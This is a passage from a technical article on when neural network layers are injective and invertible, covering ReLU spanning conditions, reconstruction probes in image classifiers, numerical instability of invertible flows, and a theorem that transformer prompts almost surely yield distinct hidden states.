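| Below 3.4 | not injective | proved by Puthawala and colleagues |
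| Below 4 | not injective | proved by Xie |
| About 6.698 | threshold | numerical estimate |
| 7 or more | injective | proved by Xie |
| 7.65 or more | injective | proved by Maillard and colleagues |
| 10.5 or more | injective | proved by Puthawala and colleagues |

Trained weights are not independent Gaussian numbers, so these thresholds don't apply to them directly. But a ReLU layer needs at least two outputs per input to be injective, whatever its weights. Many layers in common image classifiers have no more outputs than inputs, so they can't be injective over all possible inputs.

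### Leaky ReLU

A leaky ReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with 0. Different inputs to it always give different outputs, so the layer is injective whenever W has full column rank, which W can have with only n rows. Maillard and colleagues remark that anyone who only wants formal injectivity could switch to a leaky ReLU.

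The inverse divides the negative outputs by the slope, so with a slope of 0.01 it magnifies their errors a hundredfold. The inverse becomes less stable as the slope approaches zero. However, Puthawala and colleagues point out that if W also satisfies the spanning condition for an ordinary ReLU, the leaky version has the same stability guarantee whatever its slope.

Another of their examples shows that injectivity can be of little use without stability. A network that computes sin(x) on the interval from −π to π isn't injective, but adding the outputs 0.001 · ReLU(x) and 0.001 · ReLU(−x) makes it injective. The inputs π/4 and 3π/4 have the same sine, so although they are 1.57 apart, their outputs are only 0.0016 apart. Transformers mostly use smooth activation functions, which require a different analysis.

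### Inputs from a bounded region

Real inputs occupy only part of n-dimensional space. Pixel values, for example, have a fixed range. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, extended the spanning condition to bounded regions and to layers with a bias. With a bias, each output is ReLU(w · x − α), and a row is active wherever w · x is at least its threshold α.

Over the whole space, a bias can't reduce the number of rows that an injective layer needs. In a bounded region it can, because a negative threshold may keep a row active everywhere. For example, the layer

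(ReLU(x₁ + 1), ReLU(x₂ + 1))

has only two outputs for two inputs, but it is injective on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Within the square, neither ReLU changes anything, and subtracting 1 from each output recovers the input. Outside it, (−2, 0) and (−3, 0) both give (0, 1).

Haider and colleagues proved that a layer is injective on a convex or open region if the active rows span the space at every point there. The converse holds if the region is open or strictly convex, like a ball, but not for every set of data. If all inputs lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the single output ReLU(x₁) is different for each of them, although one row can't span a plane. So a layer that fails the spanning condition may still give every real photograph a different output.

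For given weights and a given region, there is a largest set of thresholds at which the rows still satisfy the condition. The layer is injective on that region if its own thresholds are no higher than these. Haider and colleagues developed two ways to approximate the largest thresholds, one based on sampling and the other on a polytope built from the rows.

### A formula for the input

The two papers with Haider as an author treat the rows as a frame, a term from signal processing for a list of vectors that spans the space and may contain more vectors than necessary. A list is a frame if there are positive constants A and B such that

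A‖x‖² ≤ Σ (w · x)² ≤ B‖x‖²

for every x, where the sum is over the rows. The best A is the square of the smallest singular value, and the best B the square of the largest. Frame theory supplies a matching list of vectors, called a dual frame, that turns the numbers w · x back into x.

For a layer without a bias, let W₊ contain the rows with positive outputs and y₊ contain those outputs. If these rows span the space, the standard dual frame gives

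x = (W₊ᵀ W₊)⁻¹ W₊ᵀ y₊

If the layer has a bias, one first adds each row's threshold to its output. The formula is linear and is the same for all inputs that activate the same rows.

Suppose the layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The input (3, 2) gives the outputs (3, 2, 0, 0, 5). The three rows with positive outputs give

W₊ᵀ W₊ = [2 1; 1 2] and W₊ᵀ y₊ = (8, 7)

and the formula returns (3, 2). Two of the outputs would be enough to find the input, but the third reduces the effect of errors. If the last output is 5.3 instead of 5, the formula returns (3.1, 2.1), so an error of 0.3 in one output becomes an error of 0.1 in each input.

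When an input lies on a boundary, the rows with positive outputs may not be enough to determine it. In this layer they are enough for (3, 0), which gives (3, 0, 0, 0, 3), because the rows with positive outputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), determine both x₁ and x₂. Without the last row, only (1, 0) would have a positive output, and we would also need the zeros to recover x₂. Since they show that neither x₂ nor −x₂ is positive, x₂ must be 0.

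Haider and colleagues suggest that tracing outputs back to inputs in this way could help people diagnose a model's behaviour and identify its biases.

### What a layer confuses when it isn't injective

The same equations describe the preimage of any output. For a layer without a bias, the preimage of y contains every x that satisfies

- w · x = yᵢ for each row whose output yᵢ is positive, and
- w · x ≤ 0 for each row whose output is 0.

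These constraints define a convex set with flat sides. Depending on the rows, the set may be a single point, a larger bounded set or an unbounded one, and the same layer can have different kinds of preimage for different outputs. With W = I and two inputs, for example, the preimage of (3, 2) is a single point and that of (0, 0) is a quadrant of the plane.

A layer with rows (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) still isn't injective, because it has only three rows. The output (3, 0, 0) comes from every point (3, t) with t between −3 and 3, but every preimage is bounded. An auditor can therefore say how different two inputs with the same output can be, which is more useful than knowing only that such inputs exist. Linear programming gives the range of each input coordinate within a preimage. Haider and colleagues also refer to work by Behrmann and colleagues on the geometry of these preimages.

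In a network with several layers, the preimage can consist of many such sets, one for each combination of active and inactive units that could produce the output.

### Checking a given layer

A direct test of the spanning condition checks every combination of rows that some input activates. There can be up to 2ᵐ combinations, or roughly mⁿ if n is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that testing the condition is coNP-complete, even if each row has at most two nonzero entries, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

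One input whose active rows don't span the space is enough to prove that a layer isn't injective, and anyone can check such an input quickly. Proving that the layer is injective is harder because it requires showing that no such input exists.

Froese and colleagues also found an algorithm whose running time is (n + 1)ⁿ times a polynomial in the size of the problem. It searches for an input whose active rows don't span the space. At each step, it finds a set of at most n + 1 rows such that every input in the remaining search region activates at least one of them. It then tries each row in turn. Each choice adds a row that is linearly independent of the previous ones, so a branch ends after at most n choices. With 5 inputs and 1,000 outputs, (n + 1)ⁿ is 7,776, while mⁿ is 10¹⁵. With the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture, the algorithm is far too slow to use. Deciding injectivity for a deep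 network is at least as hard as for one layer.

For small networks of several layers, mixed-integer programming offers another way. It optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. If an input a to a ReLU lies between −M and M, then y = ReLU(a) is equivalent to

y ≥ a, y ≥ 0, y ≤ a + M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz

where z is either 0 or 1. If z = 1, the constraints force y = a, and if z = 0, they force y = 0.

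One can test whether a network is injective on a region by taking two copies of it with separate inputs from that region, requiring their outputs to be equal, and using a solver to maximise the difference between the inputs in each coordinate. If every maximum is 0, the network is injective on the region. Otherwise the solver returns two different inputs with the same output. For the layer (ReLU(x₁ + 1), ReLU(x₂ + 1)), the maximum is 0 in both coordinates on the square from −1 to 1. On the square from −3 to 3 it is 2, and the solver might return (−1, 0) and (−3, 0).

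One can also let the outputs differ slightly, and the result then bounds the reconstruction error. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable to both copies, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. This rules out an exact certificate for most image classifiers.

### How much trained layers preserve

In large networks, researchers can instead measure how well they can reconstruct typical inputs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) does this for the convolutional layers of nine ImageNet classifiers. It measures how much of each layer's own input, rather than the original photograph, can be recovered from that layer's output.

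A convolutional layer applies the same filters to small patches of its input. A layer with 3 by 3 filters and 128 input channels reads 1,152 numbers at each position. If it has 128 filters, it outputs 128 numbers there. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to predict the patch from the layer's output at that position. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Their score is

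R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average patch scores 0.

Among layers with filters larger than 1 by 1, R² was about 1.0 in the first layer. In the last, it was between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven networks, including VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet, and 0.66 in MobileNetV2. In EfficientNet-B0, it was 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers and 0.79 in the last.

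Depth wasn't the most consistent predictor. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divided this by the number of outputs. They call the ratio effective compression. Four layers of ResNet50, all with 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs per patch, show why it is more informative than the layer's shape:

| Layer | Inputs per output | Effective compression | R² |
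|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer receives patches that vary in only about 450 directions, compared with about 970 for the fourth. Layers with an effective compression below 1 scored close to 1 at any depth. The rank correlation between effective compression and R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks, excluding AlexNet, which has too few layers. Depth correlated with R² more strongly than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97), but only weakly in ResNet50 (−0.28).

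To test whether training causes the loss, the researchers replaced each layer's weights with random ones and gave it the same patches. On average, the trained weights scored slightly lower than the random ones in eight of the nine networks. The gap was largest in AlexNet, at 0.103, and below 0.05 in the others. Most of the loss therefore comes from the layer's shape and the patches it receives rather than from its particular weights.

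These averages combine opposite effects. In SqueezeNet, the trained weights raised R² by 0.167 in the 1 by 1 layers that reduce the number of channels, and lowered it by 0.130 in the layers with larger filters. Layers trained specifically for reconstruction nearly always scored higher than both the original and random versions, so layers of the same width could preserve more information than the original ones do.

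A high score in a late layer doesn't mean one can recover the photograph from it. VGG16 scored 0.98 in its last layer when trained on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, but 0.75 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The gap was almost the same with random weights, so it comes from the patches. With fewer classes, the earlier layers seem to have left less variation for the last one to preserve.

A low score can also make the loss look larger than it is, because the probe uses the output at only one position and neighbouring patches overlap. If the layer with 128 input channels moves its filters one position at a time, its full output has as many numbers as its full input, and some details missing at one position may be recoverable from the next.

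### Why a reconstruction score is a lower bound

R² depends on both the layer and the decoder. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A linear decoder scores 0.80 on the output of a ReLU and 0.81 on the output of a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01. These scores are nearly the same, even though x can be recovered exactly from the leaky ReLU's output, while the ordinary ReLU discards every negative value. The best possible decoder would score 1 for the leaky ReLU. It would score only 0.875 for the ordinary ReLU, because its best guess is −0.5 whenever the output is 0.

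A decoder's score on new data thus shows that at least this much of the variance is recoverable, and a better decoder may recover more. Spiridonov and colleagues added small neural networks of increasing size to their linear decoder. In layers with an effective compression above 1, the scores often kept rising up to the largest size they tried, so they describe their results as lower bounds. Comparisons between trained and random weights were more reliable. In 18 of 20 cases, the weights that scored higher with the linear decoder also scored higher with the largest decoder.

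R² also gives more weight to features that vary a lot. If one feature has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, a decoder that recovers only the first still scores 0.99. In a data set such as FakeMNIST, where a single white pixel determines the class, a reconstruction could score almost perfectly and still miss that pixel.

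## Why an exact inverse can still fail numerically

A layer with an exact mathematical inverse can still fail to recover its input on a computer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the inverse multiplies the resulting errors by 1/s along a direction with singular value s, so the errors grow when s is less than 1. The inverse amplifies deliberate changes to an activation in the same way, which affects explanations that edit activations.

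### Small scale factors and rounding

Suppose an affine coupling layer has a scale factor of exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and a shift of 1. An input of 3 becomes 1.000136. The inverse subtracts 1 and divides by the scale factor, which is the same as multiplying by about 22,000.

How much rounding affects the inverse depends on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The two common 16-bit formats have fewer, with 11 in float16 and 8 in bfloat16.

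| Format | Largest rounding error just above 1 | Same error after the inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 0.0013 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 86 |

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by about 0.0000454 and then adds a shift of 1, so an input of 3 gives 1.000136. In float32, the inverse recovers 3 to within about 0.001. In float16, the output rounds to exactly 1, and the inverse returns 0. Every input between about −5 and 10 rounds to the same output, so the layer is no longer injective in float16. The shift is part of the problem because without it the output would be 0.000136, which float16 can store with a small relative error.

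*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar loss of precision in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The model's logits share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, but the top two typically differ by only 0.73. At that size, bfloat16 values are 8 apart, so rounding often loses the ranking. The model's loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68 in bfloat16, but only to 4.56 with bfloat16 weights and 32-bit arithmetic.

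Bfloat16 represents a wider range of numbers than float16, but less precisely. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) compares the two for inverting a type of matrix used in some transformers. The wider range kept one unstable method from failing outright, but every other method had larger errors in bfloat16.

### How factors multiply over layers

The inverse of a deep network undoes one layer after another, so the magnification factors multiply. In their study of exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a layer that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Applied repeatedly, starting from 1, the layer gives 0.2235, 0.1458, 0.1380 and so on, approaching 0.1372. Every starting value leads to the same limit.

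After nine layers, the value is less than 10⁻⁹ from the limit. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers in this range are 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the results from starting values of 1 and 2 may round to the same number. The inverse multiplies by 10 nine times, which turns a rounding error of 7 × 10⁻⁹ into 7. Without the factor of 0.1, the layers are additive, and Behrmann and colleagues found that the errors stayed small.

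If no layer magnifies errors, they only add up. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the hidden states of TinyLlama, a 22-layer language model, in the two 16-bit formats. The distance between the two sets of states grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 at the end. If each layer instead magnified an error by a factor of 1.1, the error would grow about 8-fold over 22 layers and about 14,000-fold over the 100 coupling layers of the bijective i-RevNet.

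### Why the i-RevNet can reconstruct its inputs

Jacobsen and colleagues inverted the i-RevNet and recovered ImageNet photographs with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, even though the network seems hard to invert because it responds only weakly to changes in most directions.

When reconstruction starts from an activation that the network has just computed, the inverse subtracts the same amounts that the network added, so the only new error comes from rounding. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 1,000 to 0.0001234 and then subtracting it gives 0.0001221.

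These errors can grow on the way back, because the inverse runs the earlier functions on slightly wrong numbers. But an error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is about 50 times the largest relative error from rounding one 32-bit number, so the growth was modest.

The weak directions cause more trouble without the explicit formula, because a search for the matching input would have to distinguish between inputs whose activations barely differ. Jacobsen and colleagues expected this kind of inversion to be difficult, and their formula avoids the search.

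### What happens when someone edits an activation

An additive layer with F(x) = 100x maps the input (1, 2) to the activation (102, 1), and the inverse subtracts the same 100 to recover (1, 2). If someone changes the activation to (102, 1.01), the inverse subtracts 101 and returns (1.01, 1). An edit of 0.01 has moved the input by about 1. The layer's singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so this magnification of about 100 is close to the largest possible.

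Rounding a stored activation has the same effect. The input (1.003, 2) gives (102.3, 1.003), which bfloat16 stores as (102.5, 1). The inverse then returns (1, 2.5). Applied to the unrounded activation, it would return exactly (1.003, 2).

This matters for counterfactuals and metamers because they start from edited activations. Projecting features onto a decision boundary, shifting them towards another class and swapping the remainders of two images all produce activations that the network didn't compute from a real input. A reconstruction test on unedited activations doesn't show how the inverse will behave on edited ones. The many weak directions may explain why the i-RevNet's blends of two pictures were noisy even for small steps.

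A weak direction can also make an explanation misleading even without rounding. Suppose a network computes the features (2x, 0.01y) and the score is the first feature plus 0.1 times the second. The score is therefore 2x + 0.001y, so x has 2,000 times as much influence as y. To lower a score of 0.101 to zero, boundary projection moves the features by 0.1 and 0.01. The inverse turns this into a change of 0.05 in x and 1 in y, which makes y look far more important. Multiplying each change by the gradient, as Zhuang and colleagues did for their importance score, gives 0.1 for x and 0.001 for y.

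### Which layers limit the magnification

Behrmann and colleagues collected limits on how much common invertible layers and their inverses can stretch distances. In the table, L is the Lipschitz constant of the function inside the layer. A neural ODE moves its input along a learned velocity field for a time T.

| Layer | Limit for the layer | Limit for its inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling | 1 + L | 1 + L |
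| Affine coupling | none over all inputs | none over all inputs |
| Invertible residual layer | 1 + L | 1/(1 − L) |
| Neural ODE | exp(L · T) | exp(L · T) |
| 1×1 convolution | largest singular value of W | 1 / smallest singular value of W |

With L = 0.9, the inverse of an additive layer magnifies errors by at most 1.9 times, and the inverse of a residual layer by at most 10 times. Multiplying these bounds over many layers usually gives a figure far above the real magnification, so Behrmann and colleagues use them mainly to compare designs.

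Affine coupling layers have no overall limit on how much they can amplify a small change in the input, because their scale factors depend on the input. If an output is x₂ times a scale computed from x₁, then a small change in x₁ changes the output in proportion to x₂, which can be arbitrarily large. A limit exists only if the inputs stay within a fixed range.

### Failures in trained flows

Behrmann and colleagues tested two published flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, which uses affine coupling, and a Residual Flow, built from invertible residual layers. They ran several kinds of images through each flow and back, and counted an inversion as failed if the error was infinite.

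| Images | Glow: failed | Glow: mean error otherwise | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | none succeeded | 0.002 to 0.017 |

The Residual Flow never failed, but it was far less accurate than Glow on CIFAR-10 itself, probably because it finds its inverse by repeated substitution and stops before reaching full precision. Glow's failures also make its probability densities unreliable for the images it fails on, because the change-of-variables formula assumes an invertible network. Researchers have used these densities to detect unusual inputs, where Glow fails most.

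Inversion can also fail on inputs that belong to the training distribution. Flows need continuous data, so researchers add random noise to the whole-number colour values of a picture. Every point within the range of this noise is an equally valid training example. For flows trained on faces, Behrmann and colleagues searched this range for the point with the largest reconstruction error. They found inputs on which both affine models failed completely, although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. One of these models restricted its scale factors to between 0.5 and 1. The Residual Flow had visible errors after five substitution steps, but these disappeared with more steps. The comparison favours the Residual Flow somewhat, since the search could use only its five-step inverse.

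Sampling can fail too, since it starts from random points instead of activations of real images. An affine model trained on faces produced pictures with undefined pixel values. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary affine model was unstable on its own samples, while an additive model and one with restricted scale factors were not. The restricted model fitted the test data as well as the ordinary one (3.50 bits per colour value against 3.51). None of these problems were obvious from training.

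### Wrong gradients in classifiers

Memory-saving training recomputes activations with the inverse, so an inaccurate inverse gives wrong weight updates. Behrmann and colleagues compared these updates with correct ones for classifiers on CIFAR-10. The two stayed close with additive layers, but with affine layers the angle between them grew rapidly until the calculation failed.

Classification training does not penalize an unstable inverse. In a simpler test, a Glow network was trained to map points in a plane to targets that lay almost on a line. To fit these targets, the network had to shrink one direction almost to nothing, and its inverse then sent some points far from where they had started.

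The classifiers show how severe this can become:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| Affine | 89.07% | infinite | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Affine, with stretching penalty | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 |
| Affine, with flow loss | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 |

For the unprotected affine classifier, 1/s is about 5 × 10¹¹, so a rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ can grow to about 30,000.

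### Stabilizing the inverse locally or everywhere

The last two rows of the table show ways to stabilize the inverse near the training data. The stretching penalty takes a random direction v of length 1 and a step ε, and adds a multiple of

‖F(x) − F(x + εv)‖ / ε

to the loss, along with the same expression for the inverse. Behrmann and colleagues used ε = 0.1. Applying the penalty at every training step tripled the training time, but applying it at every tenth step stabilized the network about as well and added only 26%.

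The other option is to add a small multiple of the normalizing-flow loss, which favors a high log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the singular values. Lowering a singular value from 1 to 0.01 reduces the sum by 4.6, while raising it by the same amount, to 1.99, adds only 0.7, so training mainly avoids very small values. The loss also penalizes large outputs, which keeps the other singular values from growing too much. The affine classifier reached 89.71% accuracy when this loss had a weight of 10⁻⁵, but only 83.28% with a weight of 10⁻³.

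Both methods act only on training inputs. For unusual inputs, Behrmann and colleagues recommend layers with a built-in limit, such as those of Residual Flows, or additive layers whose inner function has a limited Lipschitz constant. Restricting scale factors to between 0.5 and 1 helps, but inverting 24 successive factors of 0.5 still means multiplying by about 17 million.

An auditor who edits activations also needs the inverse to be stable away from the training data, because the edited activation may not resemble any that the network produced in training. Extra precision alone doesn't provide this stability. Behrmann and colleagues cite networks that undo additive layers exactly by storing the bits lost in rounding, but such an inverse would still magnify an edit.

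### Newer reversible models

Stability remains a concern in reversible language models. Gal and colleagues describe reversible networks as typically only "marginally stable", and study a simplified case in which each transformer block multiplies its input by a constant. If the update is pₗ₊₁ = pₗ₋₁ + 0.2pₗ, an error has two components, one multiplied by 1.105 at each layer and the other by −0.905. Running forwards magnifies the first component, and running backwards magnifies the second by 1/0.905, which is also 1.105. Over 32 layers, either direction can magnify an error about 24 times.

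To avoid growth in either direction, the constant has to be purely imaginary for this update, or real and negative (within limits) for an alternative called leapfrog. A block with an imaginary constant rotates its input instead of stretching it. Trained blocks don't have to meet these conditions.

*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) concerns networks that repeat one layer until the result settles. Each backward step divides by 1 − β, where β is a setting between 0.5 and 0.9, which multiplies errors by 2 to 10. A lower β makes the gradients more accurate but slows convergence. The method uses 64-bit arithmetic for additions and subtractions and 32-bit or lower for everything else.

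The number of steps can also matter. *Rex* (2025) tests reversible methods for running a diffusion model from an image to noise and back. On 100 images in 32-bit arithmetic, the simplest version of Rex had the smallest error with 10, 20 and 50 steps. The error of a competing method, O-BELM, grew with the number of steps, which the paper links to O-BELM's poor stability.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) builds a limit into models that process signals over time. The error in the reconstructed input has a guaranteed bound, both for a single layer and for a stack of layers.

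### What stability costs

A network that can't stretch or shrink space much can't represent some functions. The invertible residual classifiers, for example, made more mistakes when this constraint was tighter. For flows, one can calculate part of the effect of this constraint.

Suppose the data lie evenly on two intervals, from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. A flow has to turn a standard Gaussian, which has no gap, into these two pieces. If the inverse can stretch distances by a factor of at most 10, the gap, which has length 1, must come from an interval of the Gaussian at least 0.1 wide. The two pieces are equally likely, so this interval lies at the Gaussian's peak, and at least about 4% of samples land in the gap. Reducing this to 0.4% requires an inverse that can magnify distances, and therefore errors, by a factor of 100.

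Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows*, proved general bounds of this kind and showed that dense regions require the forward map to stretch. For example, if half of one-dimensional data lie within 0.01 of a single point, the flow must spread them over at least the middle half of the Gaussian, from −0.67 to 0.67, stretching them by a factor of at least 67. In high dimensions, the limit on the forward map matters more and the limit on the inverse less.

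*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proved that holes in the data region cause the same problem as gaps. A continuous map with a continuous inverse preserves the number of separate pieces and holes in a region. If the data region differs from the Gaussian's in either number, no flow can match it exactly, and the stretching in at least one direction must grow without limit as the match improves.

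In one set of experiments, a residual flow with 10 layers visibly placed probability outside the data region, and one with 100 layers did better. A 10-layer model that replaced the single invertible map with a continuous family of maps outperformed the 100-layer flow. However, this model no longer gives an exact density. It is also less useful for tracing outputs back to inputs, because an input no longer has a single latent vector.

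Schönlieb and Iske (2026) proved in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* that, for any density and any desired accuracy, a flow with finite bounds on stretching in both directions can match the density to that accuracy. The limitation comes from fixing those bounds in advance, because the necessary stretching may grow as the accuracy improves.

They also trained residual flows with 100 layers on two-dimensional shapes and measured the total difference between the true and learned densities. For a pattern of squares, the difference fell from 0.595 with L = 0.1 to 0.172 with L = 0.95. For two interleaving moons, it was lowest with L = 0.5, at 0.053, and rose to 0.145 with the looser limit of 0.95. Over 100 layers, the worst-case magnification 1/(1 − L)¹⁰⁰ is about 38,000 for L = 0.1 and about 10³⁰ for L = 0.5. Limiting each layer therefore guarantees little in a deep network, even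 if the real magnification is much lower.

### Checks an auditor can run

The simplest check is to run inputs through the network and back, then measure the error. The test should include unusual inputs, since Glow recovered every CIFAR-10 image but failed on random noise. Repeating it in 64-bit arithmetic helps find the cause, because an error due to rounding should shrink sharply. An auditor can also search near an input for the point with the largest reconstruction error, as Behrmann and colleagues did with images of faces.

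One can test whether edits are safe by adding a small random change to an activation, inverting the result, and dividing the size of the change in the input by the size of the change in the activation. This ratio typically understates the worst magnification, by a factor of up to √d in d dimensions, or about 390 for an ImageNet picture, so it helps to repeat the test with the edits that the explanation uses. If running the recovered input forwards doesn't reproduce the edited activation, the inversion has failed numerically. If it does reproduce it, but a tiny edit has changed the input enormously, the inverse is working correctly and the edit lies along a direction that the network shrinks strongly.

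The smallest singular values of the Jacobian near an input show the worst case directly. Behrmann and colleagues computed the full Jacobian, which is practical for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image. For an ImageNet image, the full matrix would take about 90 gigabytes in 32-bit format, so one would need an iterative method that finds only the smallest singular values.

Singular values don't fully determine reconstruction error, however. The additive classifier in the table above had a smallest singular value similar to those of the two stabilized affine classifiers, but its reconstruction error was more than 30 times as large. Its largest singular value was about 4,400, compared with 15 and 77 for the other two. Large numbers inside the network may explain the difference, because they have larger rounding errors.

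In *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) use an exact check on small ReLU networks to find the largest region around an input in which no two inputs share an output. They check one radius at a time, halving the search range after each check. In a random network with one input and two hidden layers of 10 units, no two inputs within 0.322 of −1 had the same output, and no other input within 0.553 of −1 had the same output as −1. Such a certificate rules out shared outputs in the region, but it doesn't limit how much the inverse magnifies errors there.

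## Why different prompts give different hidden states in a transformer

Most language models are ordinary transformers, which were not designed to be invertible and contain several steps that lose information. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless proved, in a paper presented at ICLR 2026, that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves open how far apart the states are and whether they stay distinct once a computer rounds them.

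### The theorem

The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most chatbots, in which the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Two different prompts collide if they give the same last-token state. With probability 1, no two prompts collide if the model meets these conditions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and prompts have a maximum length.
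- Each hidden state has at least 4 numbers, and every layer has at least one attention head, the part that lets one position draw information from others.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a convergent power series.
- The initial parameters are random and come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

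The softmax is real-analytic, and so are GELU and SiLU, two activation functions common in language models. ReLU isn't, because it has a kink at 0. "Probability 1" means that exceptions exist but a random draw has no chance of hitting one, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5.

According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all the conditions. An earlier theorem by Sutter and colleagues covered only untrained transformers, and only the hidden states at all positions taken together.

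### Why lossy steps need not cause collisions

A blog commentary on the theorem describes "this is nonsense" as the immediate reaction to it, because many parts of a transformer are not injective. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13).

A lossy step makes two prompts collide only if they reach it with values that it merges. Squaring, for example, merges 3 and −3. But if you square a thousand numbers drawn at random from a Gaussian, the results will all be different, because no two of the numbers will be exact opposites.

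This works because the set of prompts is finite. Consider a toy model that reads two tokens, each with an embedding (the vector that represents a token) of just one number. If the first token has embedding x and the second y, the last-token state is y + 0.5x. If x and y could be any numbers, (0, 1) and (2, 0) would both give 1. But a prompt can use only the embeddings in the vocabulary. With two tokens whose embeddings are a = 0.31 and b = 1.24, there are four possible prompts:

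| Prompt | Last-token state |
|---|---|
| a a | 0.465 |
| a b | 1.395 |
| b a | 0.93 |
| b b | 1.86 |

In real transformers, too, the map from input to last-token state couldn't be injective if the input could be any list of two or more vectors, because the state has fewer numbers than the input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many common building blocks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output can be produced by some continuous input. Actual prompts, however, reach only a finite number of points. Almost every point in the space of hidden states therefore comes from no prompt, and an edited hidden state usually doesn't match any prompt exactly.

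### Why almost all parameters separate two prompts

Now let the weight in the toy model be w instead of 0.5, and choose a, b and w at random. The prompts "a b" and "b a" collide when b + wa = a + wb, or

(b − a)(1 − w) = 0

The two states are equal only if a = b or w = 1. In the three-dimensional space of possible parameters, these conditions describe two planes, which have no volume. Squaring the model's result adds only two more planes where the states are equal, a = −b and w = −1. A ReLU would be much worse because it turns both states into 0 whenever a and b are negative and w is positive. This has probability 1/8 if all three are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0.

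The proof for a full transformer uses the same idea. Let θ be the list of all parameters and r(s; θ) the last-token state for prompt s. For two different prompts s and s′, define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The function h is zero at exactly the parameter settings where the two prompts collide, meaning they give the same hidden state. It is built by adding, multiplying and chaining real-analytic functions, so it is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. If even one parameter setting gives the two prompts different hidden states, h is not zero everywhere, so the prompts collide only on a set of measure zero.

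Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, and distinguish two cases:

1. The prompts have different lengths or different last tokens. Set all weights inside the layers to zero. Because each layer adds its result to its input, it now passes the hidden states on unchanged. The last-token state is then just the embedding of the last token plus a vector for its position, and one can choose these to differ between the prompts.
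2. The prompts have the same length and the same last token, but differ earlier. Set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Give the token there a nonzero embedding in one prompt and a zero embedding in the other. The head then copies different information into the two last-token states.

The second case explains the requirement of at least 4 numbers per hidden state. The construction uses three vectors at right angles to one another, one for the token and two for positions. Each must also have mean zero so that layer normalization doesn't change its direction, and this constraint takes up a fourth dimension.

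Each pair of prompts therefore collides with probability 0. Since there are finitely many pairs, the probability that at least one pair collides is also 0.

### Why training does not create collisions

Random initial parameters avoid the collision set, but training changes them. A gradient descent step with step size η and loss L replaces θ by

θ − η∇L(θ)

A gradient descent step could cause a collision, where two different prompts give the same hidden state, if it squeezed a region of parameter space onto a set with zero volume. For example, with the loss L = θ²/2 and learning rate η = 1, one step sends every θ to 0. With η = 0.1, it sends θ to 0.9θ, so different starting values stay different.

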